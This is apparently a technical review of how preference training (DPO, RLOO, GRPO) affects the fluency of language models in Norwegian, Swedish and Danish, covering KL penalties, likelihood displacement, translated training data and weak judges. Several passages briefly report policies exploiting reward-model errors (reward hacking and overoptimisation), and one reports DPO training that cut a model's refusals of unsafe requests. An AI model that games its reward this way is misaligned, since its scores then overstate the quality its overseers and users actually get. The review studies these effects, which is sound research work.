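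DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the curve given above for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data. Overoptimisation was worst in the smallest model, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

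They trace the problem to the loss, which compares only the responses in the dataset, so probability can move to responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose there are three possible responses, and annotators disagree about the first two and have never seen the third, which may be badly written. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and the third 98%.

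These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used models much weaker than current ones, and both measured the overall quality of English text, as judged by another model instead of human readers. Fluency in Norwegian could begin to fall well before overall quality peaks if better content offsets the decline, or it might not fall at all. The shape of the curves is a reason to check for a decline in fluency, but their constants can't be used to predict when one would begin.

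More recent work examines what determines how far a policy can be safely optimised. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of preference data, and asks how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever method is used to learn from them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead finetunes the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Without a KL penalty, training on an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, but a policy trained on the pessimistic one performed well despite moving far from the reference model, so a large KL divergence does not necessarily indicate damage.

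### What the KL penalty protects

The penalty is most effective against text that the reference model almost never writes. If a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats, from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ this reduces the objective by 0.92, so the response would have to score much higher than the alternatives. Garbled sentences and strings of random characters usually have reference probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the penalty keeps them out unless the scorer enormously overrates them.

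It is much weaker where the reference model already uses both the good and the bad wording. Raising the calque from 10% to 45% costs only

$$0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.10} + 0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.90} \approx 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.041, while the average score rises by 0.070, so the change raises the training objective. In an answer of 300 tokens, the change's 0.41 nats of divergence add only 0.0014 nats to the average per token. A policy with a total divergence of 10 nats per answer could have made about 24 independent changes of this size. A reader would notice them, but the average does not show whether the divergence comes from calques, better structure or politer openings.

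Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour considerably at little cost in KL divergence. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) puts it, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives the limit. For any kind of response $S$,

$$\big|\pi(S) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]}$$

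With a divergence of 0.02 nats, no kind of response can become more than 10 percentage points more common. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which any change would satisfy.

Dropping a good phrase raises the divergence even less than adopting a bad one. The divergence averages over what the policy writes now, so phrases it has stopped using contribute nothing directly. If the reference model uses a certain idiom in 10% of suitable places, dropping it entirely adds $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 nats. A scorer that slightly underrates idioms could therefore lead the policy to drop many of them, and each remaining sentence might still be grammatical.

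Li, Zhang and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers much less varied with little effect on the variety of its wording. Ordinary GRPO cut the average number of clearly different answers to the same prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. They tested in English and did not look at idioms, so their results don't show whether idioms would disappear in a language that the scorer judges less accurately.

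Strengthening the penalty reduces these effects but also reduces what the policy learns. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that policies under a tighter constraint relied more on length. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little learns the simplest feature of the preferred responses. If longer answers contain more translationese, a strong penalty could leave most of it in place.

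## What does training on translated or other models' responses do to fluency?

A policy can also learn bad phrasing from the responses it trains on, even when the scorer ranks every pair correctly by content. If the preferred response comes from a translation program or another model, training raises the probability of wording that the policy did not produce.

### One DPO update on a translated answer

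Suppose a Norwegian user asks for help with a message to a friend. The preferred response, translated from English, gives good advice but suggests ending with *jeg vil se deg neste gang*, a word-for-word translation of "I will see you next time". The rejected response, written by the policy, gives weaker advice but suggests the natural *sees neste gang*. The translation has better content, so a reward model that scores only content ranks it first.

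*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a paper on making DPO more stable, writes the gradient of the loss for one pair as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,c\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. $\Delta$ is how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since training began. It starts at zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight $c$ starts at 0.05.

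The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token of the translation gets the same weight $c$, whether it is part of the advice or the calque. But training pushes improbable tokens up more. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$. A token with probability 0.95 under the policy gets a push of $0.05c$, while one with probability 0.02 gets $0.98c$, almost twenty times as much. In a translated answer, the improbable tokens include both new information and places where the phrasing follows English.

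This rough calculation treats each farewell as a single option, with a probability of 90% for the natural one and 10% for the calque. With a step size of 2, the first update raises the calque's logit by 0.1 and lowers the natural one's by 0.1, which takes the calque from 10% to 12%. Ten such updates take it to 43%.

This effect can be larger the more consistently the scorer ranks the translation first. If it does so in a fraction $q$ of pairs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = q$, which multiplies the calque's odds by $\big(q/(1-q)\big)^{1/\beta}$. With $q = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58, which raises the calque's probability from 10% to roughly 86%. If the scorer always ranks the translation first, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the calque's probability approaches 100%.

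A judge that also favoured translationese would further reduce the policy's fluency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finetuning a judge on translated or synthetic text strengthens its bias towards machine translation, although they could not isolate this cause. If they are right, translated data could harm the policy both through the judge's labels and through the text the policy trains on.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a calque with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 samples, whereas a translated pair containing it exposes the model to it every time the pair is used in training. This more frequent exposure helps fluency if the translation is the rejected response. If both responses are translations that begin with the same words, their contributions to the gradient cancel up to the first difference, so the update does not act directly on a calque in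 the shared opening.

### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss can shrink while the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable, which shifts probability to other text. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the text that becomes more probable is as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if that text is much worse.

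The effect does not depend on long texts or large datasets, since it also appeared in models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but there the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

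A simplified example shows how this can happen. The answers lie on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and training changes only the model's position on that scale. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it towards agreement, because "No" is less negative. A step of size 1 changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 1, −1 and −2. If their probabilities start at 10%, 85% and 5%, they end at about 46%, 53% and 1%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most.

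If models represent how literal a phrasing is on a similar scale, training them to prefer a translated answer to a slightly less literal one could raise the probability of phrasing more literal than either. Training them to prefer a corrected translation to the raw one could favour wording more natural than the correction. Neither prediction has been tested directly.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues traced the effect to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

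$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{s}_w, \mathbf{s}_l\rangle - \|\mathbf{s}_w\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_w$ and $\mathbf{s}_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over all tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. If $\mathbf{s}_w = (3,1)$ and $\mathbf{s}_l = (1,3)$, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and if both are $(3,1)$, it is 0. A higher score predicts more displacement. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised finetuning term to the loss.

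This is a problem for teaching fluency with preference pairs, because the cleanest pairs differ only in wording and are also likely to have high CHES scores. In *CAPO*, for example, the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. A developer who uses such pairs should check what the policy writes after training, because the gap between the two responses can widen without the policy's writing becoming more like the preferred one.

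*DPO-Shift* (2025) later reported displacement on test data as well as on training pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pulls a response's probability back towards its reference value more strongly once it starts to fall, reduced this share to 4.21%.

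The lost probability tends to go to text that was already likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this as a possible result of DPO, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the last one occurs in the rejected response. Lowering its log-probability with a step size of 2 changes the four probabilities to about 75%, 21%, 4% and 0.05%. The second and third words also become less likely, although neither was labeled as worse. In DPO, the preferred response offsets this effect only while the two responses are still identical.

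The squeezing effect grows when the policy finds the rejected text improbable, which is common if another model wrote it. The policy's most probable phrasing would then become more probable, and less common idioms would become rarer. This might make the prose blander if the policy mostly writes natural Norwegian, but if its most probable phrasing is a calque, it would produce that calque more often.

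In a small worked case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell towards zero under standard DPO, and adding a supervised term for the preferred response prevented this. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term in full training runs, where the implicit reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2 while that of preferred ones stayed within 0.08 of zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. The supervised term keeps the policy close to the wording of the preferred response, which is undesirable for fluency if that response is a translation.

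### Swedish before and after translated finetuning

Supervised finetuning raises the probability of the training responses, as DPO does for preferred responses, but it lacks the part of the DPO update that lowers the probability of rejected ones. It usually comes before DPO, so it also shapes the reference model. Kunz used minimal pairs to track its effect on the Swedish of three models. Two have 135 million parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens of Swedish web text, one from scratch and the other after earlier training on English. The third, AI Sweden Llama, is Llama 3 8B with further training on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

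Some test pairs contrast a correct sentence with a learner's error or with a version that has a swapped or missing word. Another set has 479 idioms, such as *jämföra äpplen och päron* ("compare apples and pears"), each paired with a version in which one word is replaced, in this case by the Swedish for "oranges". A third set, from a popular book on translated Swedish, contrasts phrases such as *Låt oss ta en titt* (literally "let us take a look") with more natural ones such as *Kom så kollar vi*. Kunz draws conclusions mainly from the pairs in this third set where both versions have the same number of tokens and the natural one is clearly better. There are 98 such pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

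The models learned grammar earlier than idiomatic wording. Llama 3 had reached 95% of its final accuracy on most of the grammar tests before the Scandinavian training. It needed 1,500 updates to reach that level on word choice, 3,900 on idioms and 5,325 on the filtered translationese pairs. The small model with English training needed about 1,300 updates for grammar but 11,600 for idioms, almost its whole training run. Its accuracy on translationese levelled off early, at 69%, which suggests that it was too small to do much better.

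Kunz then finetuned the small models on 456,780 English conversations that Gemma 27B had translated into Swedish. The prompt asked for natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. AI Sweden Llama's developers had finetuned it on a different English dataset, translated with GPT-3.5. Accuracy before and after, in per cent, was:

| Test | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English first | AI Sweden Llama, 8B |
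|---|---|---|---|
| Translationese (filtered) | 58.2 → 50.0 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 82.1 → 59.7 |
| Idioms | 63.2 → 48.5 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 94.1 → 88.9 |
| Idioms without English or German counterparts | 62.0 → 40.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 | 92.0 → 84.0 |
| Learners' word choice | 77.2 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 90.2 → 87.5 |
| Swapped or missing words | 90.0 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

The large model's preference for natural Swedish over translationese fell by 22 points, while its grammar hardly changed. Kunz tracked the small models during finetuning, and most of their decline in idiomatic preferences came early, so using less translated data may not help much. The drop from 58.2% to 50% in the model trained only on Swedish is within the margin of error for 98 pairs, but the other two translationese drops are too large to be explained by chance.

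Translation may not have caused all of this. Kunz had no comparable set of native Swedish instructions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of translated text from that of finetuning in general. Kunz thinks the formality of instruction data probably contributed too, since many of the idiomatic alternatives are more typical of speech. Minimal pairs also don't test a model's own writing. However, native readers preferred the writing of the Norwegian model trained by reinforcement learning to that of the one finetuned on translated answers, which is consistent with the Swedish result.

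### Translations as the rejected responses

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tried to make translationese useful in preference training. They suspected that translation artefacts explained the poor results of earlier multilingual preference training, such as Okapi's. They used NLLB 3.3B to translate about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. For each prompt, they machine-translated an English answer from Cohere's Command model and had Command R+, a stronger multilingual model, answer directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases.

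Most pairs therefore push the policy away from translated text, though in the other 9% the translation is the preferred response. The labels can't show why the translations usually lost, since Command R+ may also have given better answers.

They trained Aya 23 8B, an instruction-finetuned model for 23 languages, in two ways. DPO used the stored pairs, all written by other models. The online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), had the policy write two responses to each prompt and compared each score with the other, so scores of 7 and 5 give advantages of 2 and −2. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with the original. The percentages of wins and losses, averaged over 23 languages, leave the rest as ties:

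| Preference data | DPO, wins and losses | RLOO, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 and 40.6 | 46.4 and 38.9 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 and 39.1 | 54.4 and 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 and 37.1 | 54.0 and 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 and 39.0 | 53.4 and 37.0 |

RLOO won more often than DPO with every dataset. With data in five languages, it also did better in the other 18, winning 54.9% of comparisons against 43.3% for DPO. But the run with 230,000 prompts got worse after half a pass through the data, and the figures above come from its best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, because the additional languages and prompts in that run gave the policy more chances to exploit errors in the reward model.

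These results provide little evidence about fluency. The judge's instructions list "grammatically correct and fluent" last among four requirements for a good answer, and the judge gives one overall verdict, so an answer can win on its content alone. GPT-4 Turbo also agreed with the training reward model on 87.3% of a sample of ranked pairs. If both fail to penalize the same kind of stilted phrasing, a policy could pick it up without losing any comparisons. The study doesn't show whether rejecting translations made Aya's prose more natural. Testing that would require native readers and a second DPO run without translated responses.

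### A model that learns from its own ranked answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) built preference pairs only from the policy's own responses. They had TranslateGemma 27B translate 20,000 English prompts into six European languages. The policy, either EuroLLM-9B or the smaller aya-3B, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model trained on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B scored them all. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one that scored closest to two standard deviations below the mean.

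Differences in average score between languages don't affect the comparison when both responses in a pair are in the same language. They were also small here, with the average scores of EuroLLM's answers differing by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. The reward model scores 88.2% on M-RewardBench, which mainly tests content.

On EuroEval, a set of tests of comprehension, knowledge and language, DPO improved EuroLLM's average in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone and jointly). The largest gain was 3.6 points and the largest loss was 1.3. For aya-3B, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott count improvements in 11 of 14 settings, but their published averages improve in only seven, and none changed by more than 0.6 points. Finetuning on translated answers usually lowered scores, by up to 11.3 points. In open-ended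 tasks, a Qwen judge preferred both DPO models to the models they were trained from in all seven languages, while a second judge rated aya-3B's DPO model slightly below the original in Danish and English.

None of this measures the fluency of what the models write, and the study has no human evaluation. The closest substitutes are two Danish tests, one on telling acceptable sentences from faulty ones and one on knowledge of idioms. They are useful here because the published results cover EuroLLM-9B with training text from several sources:

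| Training | Source of the responses | Acceptability | Idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 57.7 |
| Supervised | Original English answers | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| Supervised | Danish translations of those answers | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| Supervised | aya-3B's highest-scoring Danish answers | 38.2 | 44.2 |
| Supervised | EuroLLM's own highest-scoring Danish answers | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| DPO | Pairs of aya-3B's answers | 48.8 | 57.7 |
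| DPO | Pairs of EuroLLM's own answers | 49.8 | 57.9 |

Acceptability scores fell under every kind of supervised finetuning, even on English text with no Danish in it, so translationese can explain only a small part of that loss. Idiom scores depended more clearly on the source of the training text. English answers left the score unchanged and the model's own answers barely lowered it, while translations lowered it by 5 points and aya-3B's answers by 13. The 13-point drop left EuroLLM below aya-3B's own score of 52.6, so EuroLLM did not simply take on aya-3B's level of knowledge.

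Under DPO, the source of the responses hardly mattered on either test. The comparison between good and bad responses might explain this, but so might the learning rate, which was 40 times lower for DPO than for supervised finetuning. Supervised finetuning at a lower learning rate might have preserved the idioms too.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that DPO needs on-policy data to produce gains. Their figures support this in part. When they trained on all languages together, EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points from its own answers and 0.2 from aya-3B's. When they trained on one language at a time, the gains were 0.7 and 0.1, but both are about 0.2 without Italian, which has only three test sets and gave erratic results elsewhere in the study. Danish did better with aya-3B's answers in both settings. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so aya-3B's candidate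 answers probably differed less and gave weaker contrasts for training.

They also tried online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Its score on the Danish tests stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while DPO on stored responses gained about 0.6. They suggest that online training amplifies the reward model's biases because the policy keeps adapting to its scores. The online run covered only one language and used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as only suggestive.

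This is consistent with Dang and colleagues' finding that online training works better. In their comparison, the offline pairs came from other models, so going online changed both which model generated the text and when. In *CROCO*, the policy generated the text either way, and only the timing and the number of samples changed. Together, the two studies fit the view that training on the policy's own text matters more than generating new text at every step.

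### How the sources differ

Responses that the policy generates once, before training, mostly contain phrases it already uses fairly often. A phrase that occurs in 1% of its answers has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 samples, while one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance. Foreign wording is therefore unlikely to enter the data, although the scorer can still select a rare calque when one appears. Stored responses also become outdated. If displacement makes a stilted phrase more common during training, that phrase may be missing from the stored pairs, in which case the data do nothing to reduce it. Online training would sample and score the phrase, but this helps only if the scorer recognises the fault.

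Another model's responses can contain phrases that the policy rarely writes. This can help if the other model writes the language better, as Dang and colleagues expected of Command R+. If the policy trains on a weaker model's responses, it may lose idioms it could already use.

Translated answers also tend to repeat the same faults. An odd preposition in one answer and an odd verb in another produce updates with little in common, but when a program copies English sentence structure in thousands of answers, the updates add up. Choosing the best of several translations by content doesn't help, because all of them share the pattern. A developer who has only translated answers can still use them as rejected responses if a model that writes the language well supplies the preferred ones, but no one has measured how much this improves the policy's wording.

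## Can a judge that writes badly train a model that writes well?

A policy that trains only on its own responses never has to imitate a translator's phrasing, so it might keep writing well even if its judge writes badly. Samuel and colleagues tested this in Norwegian Bokmål, and native speakers preferred the trained policy's prose to its judge's in 91.8% of comparisons. A judge's weak command of a language therefore need not carry over to the policy. This may not hold for every judge, because the experiment varied how well the judges wrote but did not establish which wording they rewarded.

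### The training recipe

The policy started as NorMistral 11B. The researchers' group, the University of Oslo's Language Technology Group, made this model by further pretraining Mistral Nemo's base model on 250 billion tokens of Scandinavian, Sámi and English text and computer code, repeating the open Norwegian texts four times. The policy's fluency has to come from this stage, because no later stage trains it on Norwegian written by people or other models.

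Samuel and colleagues then used supervised finetuning to teach the model to answer requests, making a single pass of 31 updates through LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen English conversations. They kept this stage short so that the model would not forget its Norwegian.

The final stage, reinforcement learning, used prompts from No Robots, an English dataset of about 10,000 requests with human-written answers. The translation model Tower-Plus 72B translated the prompts into Norwegian. In each update, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and the judge, Mistral Nemo, scored all 1,024 from 1 to 10. Only the judge saw the human-written English answers, so the policy read translated prompts but learned to write only from its own responses.

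For one prompt, the gradient of the loss, before the KL penalty, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x,\,y_{i,<j})\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is response $i$, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, $y_{i,j}$ is its token $j$, and $A_i$ is its normalised advantage within the group of eight. Dividing by the total length of the group gives all tokens the same basic weight. If the formula divided each response by its own length, a token in a bad 300-token answer would receive only a third of the correction given to a token in an equally bad 100-token answer, and the policy could drift towards rambling.

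The KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$, compares the policy at every position with the reference model, an earlier version of the policy. It uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which makes it less noisy than a common shortcut that uses only the token the policy wrote. Suppose the policy gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% and the reference model gives each 50%. The shortcut yields 0.18 when the policy writes the first word and −0.22 when it writes the second, while the full calculation always yields the true value, 0.02.

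For comparison, Samuel and colleagues finetuned the same checkpoint on the No Robots answers, which Tower-Plus had also translated. The third model they compared was Mistral Nemo, the judge.

### What native speakers preferred

The model trained by reinforcement learning won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model trained on translated answers and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo, the judge. The model trained on translated answers won 87.5% of its own comparisons with Mistral Nemo, so most of the advantage over the judge probably comes from the Norwegian pretraining that both trained models shared.

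About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian-trained models were ties. With ties counted as half a win, a win rate of 67.5% means that the model trained with reinforcement learning won about 51 of 100 comparisons and lost about 16. Both models usually wrote good Norwegian, and Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese in the finetuned model's answers.

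In the sample outputs, one checkpoint of the finetuned model began a description of Eurovision with *Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest*, which copies the English opening "First held in 1956" and sounds almost ungrammatical in Norwegian. A later checkpoint wrote *på en natt i mai* for "on one night in May", although Norwegian needs no preposition there. Mistral Nemo made more obvious mistakes, such as *deres intime og personlige tonen* ("their intimate and personal tone"), where the noun should not have a definite ending after the possessive.

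However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy text. Finetuning made three passes through the translated answers in batches of 32, which takes about 940 updates. Reinforcement learning on the same number of prompts in batches of 128 takes about 230, and it also used half the learning rate and a KL penalty. The finetuned model may therefore have moved further from its pretrained Norwegian for reasons unrelated to translation. On the other hand, reinforcement learning used eight responses per prompt instead of one.

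A fairer control would finetune the policy, with supervision, on its own best-scoring responses. In *CROCO*, this barely lowered a model's score on Danish idioms, while training on translated answers lowered it by five points. That supports the explanation based on the source of the text, but Samuel and colleagues did not train such a model in Norwegian.

### Eight judges

One judge could be an exception, so Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven others. They measured each judge's reading comprehension on NorQuAD, a Norwegian question-answering test. They also gave the judges writing tasks in Norwegian, including summaries, and Llama 3.3 70B compared the results with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The fluency scorer then graded the writing of the judges and of the policies they trained. All figures are percentages:

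| Judge | Judge's fluency | Trained policy's fluency | Reading comprehension | Win rate on writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 29.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 20.2 |
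| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 57.7 |

The judges' fluency ranges from 39.0% to 84.2%, but the fluency of the policies trained with them ranges only from 92.1% to 94.2%. The policy trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1%, exactly the average of the eight policies. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's fluency is 0.067.

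Eight judges are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.74. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for a straight-line fit, though, replacing the least fluent judge with the most fluent one would raise the policy's fluency by only about 2 points.

The policies' scores also look closer together than they are, because converting them to percentages compresses high scores. On the scorer's raw scale they span about 0.33, roughly half the 0.68 gap between reinforcement learning and translated finetuning. Some of the 0.33 spread is probably noise, since the policy trained with Mistral Large scores 94.2% in the table but stayed around 93% in a longer run, a difference of about 0.2 on the raw scale.

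Samuel and colleagues see no clear relation between the policies' fluency and the other two measures of the judges. But in their figures, the correlation for the writing tasks is 0.77. With three measures and eight judges, this may be due to chance. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did best on those tasks, also trained a policy of slightly below-average fluency. If the relation is real, a more capable judge trains a slightly more fluent policy, perhaps because the judge grades readability more consistently.

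### Fluency during training and the effect of the first finetuning

In the longer run, with Mistral Large as the judge, fluency rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 updates, as the policy stopped replying in English. It then stayed at that level until the run ended, around update 500. The model trained on translated answers started from the same checkpoint and also learned to reply in Norwegian, but its fluency fell to 85.7% because the translated wording lowered fluency more than the switch to Norwegian raised it.

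The early rise makes it harder to tell whether reinforcement learning fully preserved the quality of the Norwegian. Suppose 10% of the replies were in English at the start and scored 30% for fluency. The Norwegian replies would then have averaged 93.9%, and a later score of 93% would hide a small decline. Scoring only the Norwegian replies at every checkpoint would show whether their quality fell. A large decline after update 50 is unlikely, because the score stayed stable for the rest of the run.

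The first finetuning had a lasting effect on fluency. The standard recipe, one pass through the English conversations, led to a final fluency of 94.2%. Two passes led to 93.2% and four to 92.8%. When Samuel and colleagues instead used one pass through a machine-translated version of the dataset, the policy ended at 91.0%, even after reinforcement learning on its own text.

Each setting has only one reported result, so the differences between the English runs could be noise. The drop after translated finetuning is larger and fits what Kunz found in Swedish, where models quickly lost their preference for idiomatic wording. Reinforcement learning did not fully remove the faults introduced by a very short round of finetuning, which shows a limit of the method.

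Better translation reduces the damage from supervised finetuning. Training on Tower-Plus translations gave a fluency of 85.7%, compared with 82.4% for MADLAD-400, 75.5% for NLLB-200, 73.4% for Seed-X and 68.2% for a small OPUS model. The OPUS result may exaggerate the problem, because the fluency scorer learned to mark down back-translations from the same OPUS collection. Even with Tower-Plus, the model scored 6.5 points below the policy trained with Mistral Nemo as the judge. A better translator might narrow this gap further.

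### Why the judge's own prose matters so little

Samuel and colleagues argue that the policy stays fluent because training never pushes it towards text that it did not write. Training uses the judge's score but not its written comments, which are in English.

A simplified case shows how strong this protection is. Suppose the policy chooses between a few phrasings and each has its own adjustable logit. The average push that reinforcement learning gives to the logit of phrasing $y$ is

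$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ is its average score and $\bar r$ is the average score over all phrasings. If a calque has a probability of 10% and scores 7.2 while the natural phrase scores 7.0, the average is 7.02 and the push is 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.018. Supervised finetuning on an answer that contains the calque pushes its logit by $1-\pi(y)$, or 0.9, which is 50 times as much. If the calque's probability is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is about 50,000. These figures assume that the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, so that normalisation leaves the push unchanged.

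If a judge gives fluent and faulty phrasings the same score on average, training isn't expected to favor either, however badly the judge itself writes. A judge biased toward a fault can do more harm when the policy already makes that fault often, because training can then reinforce it in many responses. NorMistral's pretraining presumably made such faults rare.

Samuel and colleagues' other explanation is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. They cite earlier work in which strong models outperformed the weaker models whose labels they learned from, and in which judges predicted human preferences between answers they could not have written as well themselves. This helps explain how the policy became more helpful, since a judge with an English reference answer mainly has to understand the Norwegian response and compare the content.

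The idea that a judge can recognise better writing than it can produce is less convincing as an explanation of fluency. If the judge reliably recognised and rewarded good Norwegian, reinforcement learning should have repaired more of the damage from finetuning on translated data. The models' poor grammar judgments in *M-GATE* also suggest that recognising errors may be harder than avoiding them. The policy's fluency is easier to explain if the judge hardly affected the wording.

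### A blind reward or a biased one?

Most of the Norwegian results are what we would expect from a reward that is insensitive to fluency. Such a reward leaves the wording roughly unchanged, so fluency should hold steady during training, earlier faults should remain, and changing the judge should make little difference.

Evidence from Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, makes this insensitivity plausible. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares the scores of language-model judges with those of native speakers. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for language correctness, which is not reliably different from zero. On correctness, the judges also ranked GPT-2 above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way around. This suggests that a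 judge that barely detects small differences can still consistently misjudge whole styles of writing.

A reward that favours unnatural wording should make fluency decline further as training continues. The Norwegian runs showed no such decline, possibly because the judges had no such bias, differences in content outweighed it, or the policy wrote too few calques for it to matter.

The test with eight judges does not distinguish between these explanations, because writing and scoring are separate skills. Qwen 2.5 14B writes poor Norwegian, but it may give natural Norwegian a higher score. None of the judges had a known preference for disfluent text. Since the annotated comparisons are public, researchers could have each judge score both responses in a pair and check whether it favours the less fluent one when the content is equally good.

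### How far the result reaches

Every judge in the test understood Norwegian well, and even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 86.4% of the comprehension questions correctly. Samuel and colleagues say that the judge must understand the language, but they did not test how well. A judge that misread many responses would give nearly random scores, so the policy might stay fluent but learn little.

The English reference answer made the judge's task easier too. It could also have increased the judge's preference for English-like phrasing, as an English line in the prompt did when models scored Swedish translations. The stable fluency score suggests that this effect, if present, was small.

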